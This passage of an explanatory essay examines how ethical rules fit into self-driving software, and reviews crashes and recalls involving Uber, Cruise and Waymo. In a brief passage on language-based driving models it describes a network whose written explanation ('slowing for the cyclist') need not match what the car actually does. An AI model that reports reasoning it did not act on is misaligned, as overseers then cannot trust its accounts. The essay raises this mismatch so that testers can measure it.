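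A company can have people score the car's choices and train software to score well, but the scoring system already contains a value judgement. Waymo's raters took as many points off a path for breaking the law as for driving unsafely, so a path that safely crosses a solid line to get round an obstacle could lose as many points as one that passes a cyclist dangerously close. Using the survey answers about crash victims instead would bring in all the disagreement those surveys found.

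Engineers can still test some ethical requirements without knowing the right answer. For example, to test the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, a tester can run the same scene twice with a different pedestrian and check that the car behaves the same way. Yoldas and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models, using written descriptions, and found large differences in some of them. A tester can also make a crossing more dangerous and check that the car doesn't speed up. These tests catch inconsistency, but a car that drove equally close to every pedestrian at the same speed would pass the first test even if it endangered them all.

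Agreed answers could also build up over time. The Ethics Commission suggested that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of traffic scenarios and use it to develop common standards, including acceptance tests. It also wanted an independent public agency to study accidents involving automated vehicles and draw lessons from them. If such a body decided that 1.2 metres was too close at 50 km/h, companies could test for that, as they test for a pedestrian, though people might still think the decision was wrong.

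The contrast with perception holds for most objects on the road, because looking more closely settles what they are. But people can disagree about whether half-dismantled roadworks still close a lane, and nobody can label what stayed hidden behind a van throughout a recording.

### Where does a rule go in an end-to-end driver?

Even after people agree on a rule, the software may have no place to put it. In a modular car, an engineer who wants to leave cyclists more room can change a minimum distance from 1.5 to 1.8 metres. An end-to-end system may have no such number. The distance it leaves results from millions or billions of learned values, none of which stands for a cyclist.

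One remedy is to add a separate rule checker that rejects any path the network proposes if it breaks a rule, such as Mobileye's formula for a safe distance. Anyone can inspect the checker's code, and engineers can sometimes prove that it applies the rule correctly. But the checker needs the cyclist's position, so the car needs a list of objects after all. If the checker rejects a path, the car also needs a safe alternative, which may have to come from a conventional planner.

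Engineers can also put the rule into the training. The 2025 system EthicAR was penalised for imposing risk on other people and rewarded for making progress. This affects the whole path instead of just blocking the worst paths, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule, so testers have to watch how it drives. To be 95 per cent confident that it breaks a rule in fewer than one in 10,000 situations of a given kind, they need about 30,000 varied tests without a failure, and they have to repeat the tests whenever the network is retrained.

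A third approach uses language. Nvidia's Alpamayo, a research model released in late 2025, produces a written account of its reasoning as well as a path. Engineers could give such a model an instruction like "leave cyclists extra room in strong wind" and read its explanation. That makes some mistakes easier to find, such as when the explanation mentions a clear road but there is a cyclist ahead.

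But a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the path followed from it. A network that has learned to produce both may output "slowing for the cyclist" while the car barely slows down. Testers can measure that mismatch. If the car does slow down, it is much harder to tell whether the cyclist was the reason or whether it would have slowed on an empty road too. To find out, testers would have to remove the cyclist from the scene and run it again. Using language also brings back the problem of open standards, because "extra room" is no more exact than "careful".

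The commission says self-learning systems should be deployed only if they meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle and don't undermine its other rules, but it doesn't say how to show this. The Department for Transport left explainability out of its draft principles, to deal with it elsewhere in the regulations, and based them on behaviour that an examiner can test. That suits a trained network fairly well, because an examiner can watch how it passes a cyclist without finding the rule inside it, as with a learner driver. But an examiner who has seen a person pass three cyclists safely can reasonably expect that person to manage a fourth in a yellow raincoat, and can't assume the same of a neural network.

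Even a precise rule can be hard to implement in a car's software. Waymo had to recall its software over how its cars handled school buses, although the law on stopping for them is far clearer than any rule about fairness.

### Is an imperfect rule good enough?

An engineer could reply that she only needs a rule that somebody with authority has chosen, whether or not it is morally correct. She can then build and test it, as road builders do with speed limits that nobody thinks are perfect.

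The Ethics Commission recognised that its rule of putting people before property could go wrong. A car that hits a road tanker to avoid injuring a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and damage to the wrong installation might cut off a city's electricity and hurt many more people. Software would have to predict these consequences to handle every case correctly. The commission adopted the simple rule anyway, because it was feasible and could be expected to bring the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases. Similarly, according to the notes to the Deutscher Bundestag bill, a list of rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps, so a general framework is more appropriate.

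The reply is right about several of the obstacles. If a legislature decided that a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death and that cars must brake for a 1 per cent chance of a pedestrian, engineers would have an exchange rate and a threshold. They could also test the software against these numbers, since a car that failed to brake at 2 per cent would break the rule. The legislature's decision wouldn't prove that the numbers are morally right, but engineers could write the software without that proof.

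It wouldn't make the car's 1 per cent accurate, though, or show that a trained network brakes when it should. These are serious technical problems, but they aren't specific to ethics. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on perception and prediction, and an engineer has the same trouble showing that a network has learned a rule about indicators. The difficulty specific to ethics is mostly the choice of numbers, which is political.

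Political difficulties can be as hard to resolve as technical ones. Even a standard with no numbers in it, "competent and careful", divided respondents when an earlier British government proposed it, with 56 per cent in favour and 39 per cent against. A minister who set a braking threshold would have to defend it to the family of the first person hit by a car that didn't brake because the threshold wasn't met. Companies don't seem eager for exact rules either. techUK supports the decision to avoid numerical targets, and asks for more guidance but also for flexibility in applying the principles.

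In 2020 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said that democratic legislators would have to decide how to balance reducing the number of accident victims against keeping traffic flowing efficiently. Neither the German provision nor the British draft puts a figure on that balance. A company's software needs one, so either its engineers choose it or a neural network learns it from the driving it was trained on.

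## What has made self-driving cars fail on the road?

Companies rarely publish the numbers in their driving software, but crashes and recalls show how some of them work in practice. Several failures have left enough evidence to ask, for each, whether the car detected what mattered, whether it interpreted it correctly, whether grip played a part, what the car did, and whether it had to choose whom to harm.

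### A second without braking in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was still more than 100 metres away. It was travelling at about 70 km/h, and a car at that speed can stop in about 25 metres on dry asphalt. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers hadn't accounted for people who cross the road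 away from a crossing.

About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was coming, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay because of false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. By a rough calculation, braking hard immediately would have cut the impact speed from about 63 km/h to about 25 km/h.

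The delay was an ethical judgement in the broad sense, and an extreme one, about how strong the evidence of a hazard must be before a car brakes. It was defensible only if the safety driver was watching the road. But the car never faced a choice between hitting Herzberg and hitting someone else, and it had already lost more than four seconds before the delay began because its software kept changing its classification of her.

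### Pulling over with a woman under the car

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, the car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was trapped underneath. The car then pulled over, as its programming required after a collision, and dragged her about six metres at up to 7 mph.

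Cruise told NHTSA in a recall filing that November that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is sensible after a side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane at night endangers everyone behind it, but it could kill a person trapped under the car. Few people would object to the value judgement behind the rule, but the car applied it after misidentifying the type of collision.

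FreightWaves reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also found earlier mistakes. The software couldn't recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, and it lost track of her after the impact.

California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors has lost more than $8 billion on the company. Cruise made matters worse by leaving the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

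### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then started moving again too soon. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin, Texas, and six in Atlanta, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, a student was still crossing the street.

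Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The company had designed its software not to hold up "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. This caused no trouble with stopped school buses until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

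The cars detected the buses and usually responded correctly at first. But the new prediction method falsely indicated that they were blocking somebody, and the planner ranked getting out of the way above staying put. Waymo's fix reversed that ranking. The company finished installing it on 17 November 2025 and told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on a dry street in clear weather, School Bus Fleet reports. Its software queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", according to the NTSB, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed that bus, all driven by people except the Waymo.

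The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) mentions another case two days later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March. The query hasn't yet established why the later violations happened, and the January case shows that they may not all have the same cause as the first ones.

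### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The defect affected 3,791 vehicles, which might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

Detecting water is much easier than measuring its depth, because cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface. Depth matters because deeper water takes more weight off the tyres, which reduces their grip. A Waymo weighs about 2,450 kg and covers roughly eight square metres of road, so every 10 centimetres of water above its underside supports about 800 kg. About 30 centimetres would lift all the weight off the tyres, leaving them with no grip until water leaked into the car.

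A car should slow down for a puddle, but stopping for every puddle on a 40 mph road would risk rear-end collisions, so engineers have to decide how likely deep water must be before the car stops. That choice involves some weighing of harms, but nobody at Waymo defended driving into a flood as the better option, and the company's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

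### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that the car sped up even though there were signs, lights and police in the distance.

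In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise a closed lane is a perception problem. If the car recognises the closure but enters the lane anyway, perhaps to avoid a slow lorry, its planner has ranked the two dangers wrongly. Waymo wrote that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the ramp signs, but it left both explanations open for the Bay Area. The remedy changed both how the software recognises these zones and how it ranks hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

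Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market the same day.

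Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. On 30 November, Waymo's only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

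Remote assistance is also harder to provide on freeways. On a city street, a robotaxi that can't handle a situation can stop and wait for a remote assistant. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor at the Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 mph. At that speed, a car travels more than 150 metres during a five-second exchange.

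### The officer who disappeared from view

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, about police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, one of its cars stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer and the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account of the filing, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was hidden from view after giving directions. Waymo had completed an update on 6 November.

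The car obeyed the officer's gesture but stopped treating the instruction as in force once it could no longer detect the officer. The main problem was therefore not the difficulty software has in interpreting gestures. Uber's and Cruise's cars also stopped using useful information within seconds. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and Cruise's lost track of the woman its car had just run over.

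### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, while parents were dropping off their children. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road in front of it, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board found that it braked but struck her near its front-right headlight, and that she reported minor injuries that didn't require an ambulance.

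The Los Angeles Times puts the speed at impact at around 6 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about the same distance as stopping from just under 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, or roughly 16²). A car travelling at that lower speed and braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached her. The speeds are rounded, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests that driving one or two miles an hour slower would have avoided the collision.

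NHTSA opened an investigation within a week. The agency said in its *ODI Resume* (2026) that it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the children on the street. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby. The agency's question is ethical in the broad sense, because physics alone can't determine how much slower a car should go when a child it can't see might run out.

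It was not a dilemma case. The car braked, and neither agency has described another path on which it would have hit somebody else.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Detected what mattered? | Understood it? | Did grip matter? | What the car did | Choice of whom to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 seconds ahead | No, its classification kept changing | No | Delayed braking by a second | No |
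| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Not the woman under the car | No, it assumed a side collision | No | Pulled over | No |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Yes | Partly, it wrongly predicted that it was in the way | No sign of it | Drove on to clear the road | No |
| Waymo, school bus, January 2026 | Yes, but it was unsure about the signals | No, the remote assistant was wrong | No | Drove on after the answer | No |
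| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Yes | Partly, it treated the water as a reason only to slow down | Possibly, since deep water lifts the tyres | Slowed but kept going | No |
| Waymo, freeway closures, spring 2026 | Unclear | Not always | No sign of it | Entered closed lanes | No |
| Waymo, police officer, 2026 | Yes, at first | No, it dropped the instruction | No sign of it | Moved off | No |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, 2026 | Apparently, since it braked | Under investigation | No sign of it | Approached at 17 mph, then braked | No |

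As the last column shows, none of the investigations or recalls describes a car that had to decide whom to hit. The most common problem is that the software detects an object but misinterprets it.

Few of the failures have involved tyre grip, but that doesn't show that grip is easy to measure, because Waymo runs its service mainly in places with little snow and has suspended it in bad weather.

### When is a wrong priority an ethical mistake?

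Several of these cars had software that ranked its goals wrongly. The school bus software ranked keeping out of the way above waiting, and the freeway software may have ranked avoiding other hazards above staying out of a closed lane. A philosopher could call both value faults, because the software gave too much weight to one good goal and too little to another, but an engineer would more likely call them planning faults and correct the ranking.

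Two of the eight cases depend mainly or partly on a contested value judgement, meaning that people who knew all the facts would still disagree about what the car should have done. People might well disagree about whether 17 mph was too fast beside a school, or whether Uber was entitled to rely on a safety driver to cover for a one-second delay. But nobody thinks a car should pass children boarding a school bus to avoid getting in the bus's way, so Waymo could fix that priority without settling any moral dispute. Counting every wrong priority as ethical would add the school buses of 2025 and perhaps the freeway closures and the flood.

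The filings don't always give enough detail to sort the failures even that much. Waymo writes its own recall reports, and in the three quoted here it left the field for the cause of the defect blank and put any explanation under the description of the defect. Its use of "and/or" makes it impossible to tell how many of the freeway incidents were perception failures. The flood filing describes only the incident of 20 April, although Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water on 4 April. There may be a good reason for the omission, such as a lower speed limit on the other road, but outsiders can't check it from the filing.

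A company also has some interest in how it describes a fault. "Our software failed to recognise the cones" sounds like a problem that more data will solve, while "our software decided the cones mattered less" may worry a jury. There is no evidence that Waymo chose its words for this reason, but the Cruise case shows that a company under pressure can leave the most important fact out of its report.

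Nearly all the recent evidence comes from Waymo, because it operates far more driverless cars than its American rivals. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had only 18 crashes in California in the first nine months or so of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Many more Teslas are on the road, but most of their crashes with automation engaged involve a driver who was supposed to be watching. Another company's cars, running different software, might fail in other ways.

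### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

A list of failures doesn't show how often they happen. By July 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without anyone at the wheel. According to company figures quoted by the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, they had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads, 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injuries and 84 per cent fewer cyclist crashes. In October, a company statement in the Los Angeles Times compared the total distance to driving Route 66 more than 110,000 times, or about 270 million miles. Rivers notes that Waymo was by then claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

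To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo divides its cars' crashes by the miles they have driven, then estimates the same rate for people from police crash records and traffic counts in the same cities. Waymo's figure includes crashes no matter who was at fault. Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 that the Los Angeles Times reviewed, 82 happened while the Waymo was standing still.

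The human crash rate is harder to estimate than the robotaxi rate because companies must report even fairly minor robotaxi crashes, while many drivers never report theirs to the police. If police records miss a third of the crashes in which somebody is slightly hurt, the true human rate is one and a half times the recorded one. Suppose the records show two such crashes per million miles for human drivers, and robotaxis have 0.6. The robotaxi rate is then 70 per cent lower than the recorded human rate and 80 per cent lower than the true one. Waymo makes a correction of this kind for minor injuries. The correction matters much less for serious crashes, because people usually report them.

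Waymo's record in Los Angeles includes no serious-injury crashes, against 11 expected for human drivers. If the expected figure is right, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and we could be 95 per cent confident that Waymo's true rate is at least 70 per cent lower than the human rate. But the newspaper's own review found that "fewer than 1%" of this year's crashes in the county caused a suspected serious injury, which might mean none, or one of the 186. The company and the newspaper may also have covered different dates or areas.

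There have still been too few deaths to conclude much about how Waymo compares with human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average driving over 270 million miles would produce about three. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, and the Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The national average also includes fast country roads, where Waymo doesn't drive.

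Independent researchers mostly accept the direction of the result but question how widely it applies. Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they are probably safer than people in most conditions, "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". Other critics told the newspaper that companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify incidents. Slotkin notes that analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions to Waymo's, but Waymo employees wrote the 2025 analysis he links to. The IIHS, which insurers fund and Waymo doesn't control, found its 68 per cent reduction in a broader and milder group of crashes than Waymo's headline figure covers, so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

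Waymo's cars could have far fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still be worse at one thing, such as staying out of closed freeway lanes. Those incursions haven't injured anyone so far, so they don't affect the injury statistics. The DMV acted because of the risk to construction workers, without waiting for injuries to appear in the statistics.

### Which human driver should a car have to beat?

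The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or reading a message, and they cause a large share of the worst crashes. A self-driving car could therefore beat the average and still drive worse than a sober person who is paying attention.

Researchers have tried to make the comparison stricter with reference-driver models, which simulate a driver with a fixed response time and braking strength in the same situation as the car. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping includes one for when another vehicle cuts in ahead. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. The automated car should avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided.

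Waymo used such a model after the Santa Monica crash. It said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, compared with 6 mph for its car. If both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, the car needs 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph, while the human needs 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, a distance that takes about 0.3 seconds to cover at 17 mph. A difference of 0.3 seconds in the assumed response time is enough to explain the gap between the two impact speeds, and people's response times vary by more than that.

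The model also starts the human driver at 17 mph, so it tests only how well somebody reacts once the child appears. A careful driver who saw the queue of cars and the crossing guard might already have slowed to 12 mph, and NHTSA's inquiry is about that earlier decision. To model that decision, the designers of a reference driver would have to choose how fast a careful person approaches a school, which is the value judgement the model was supposed to help with.

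### Half a million rides a week

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, and Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless service in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This expansion did not require agreement on whom a car should sacrifice in a crash. Authorities have restricted the cars, and companies have withdrawn them, because of construction zones, floods and a false report about a pedestrian whom a car had dragged. If "hardest" means the problem that most limits where the cars may drive, this is strong evidence against the narrow claim that choosing whom to sacrifice is the hardest problem.

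Waymo's record is weaker evidence that dilemmas are rare. Even if none occurred in its 270 million miles, and somebody would have noticed if one had, we could be 95 per cent confident only that they happen less than once every 90 million miles. At that rate, Americans would face about 33,000 dilemmas in the 3 trillion miles they drive each year. Hardly anyone thinks there are that many, but Waymo's record can't rule it out.

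Running a service also doesn't show that a company has solved the broader ethical problem. On every ride, Waymo's cars divide risk between passengers and pedestrians according to priorities that few people outside the company have seen. Waymo's service shows that regulators will let companies deploy cars while those priorities remain open to dispute.

Asking for help when in doubt is a good rule for one car, but it can block traffic across a city when hundreds of cars follow it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and some asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and cars blocked junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions, and Slotkin writes that nobody was hurt.

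### How safe is safe enough?

Slotkin thinks the public expects too much of self-driving cars. About 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, and the power cut got more attention than those deaths. He argues that people compare the cars with an idealised version of themselves, and that delaying the cars leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made a related argument in 2017. In most of the scenarios they simulated, introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than people saved more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

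This argument is powerful if only the total number of deaths matters. Suppose that over some period human drivers in a city would kill 100 people, ten of them construction workers, and robotaxis would kill 30, 20 of them construction workers. Seventy fewer people would die, but the risk to construction workers would double, and they may never ride in a robotaxi. The British government's draft principles oppose a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, so under them the robotaxi company might have to reduce the workers' risk first.

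School buses raise the same difficulty in a milder form. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. It recalled the software anyway. The comparison is relevant because people also break this law, as five human drivers did when they passed the Austin bus in January. Even if Waymo's cars did this less often than people, many parents would say that wasn't good enough, because the law is clear and a company can correct all its cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Others would reply that every month spent demanding more than human performance leaves human drivers, who would be worse, on the road.

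More miles will make the crash rates more exact and will eventually show whether the cars prevent deaths as well as injuries. Regulators will still have to decide whether to allow a car that is twice as safe as the average driver or require one that is as safe as the best drivers.
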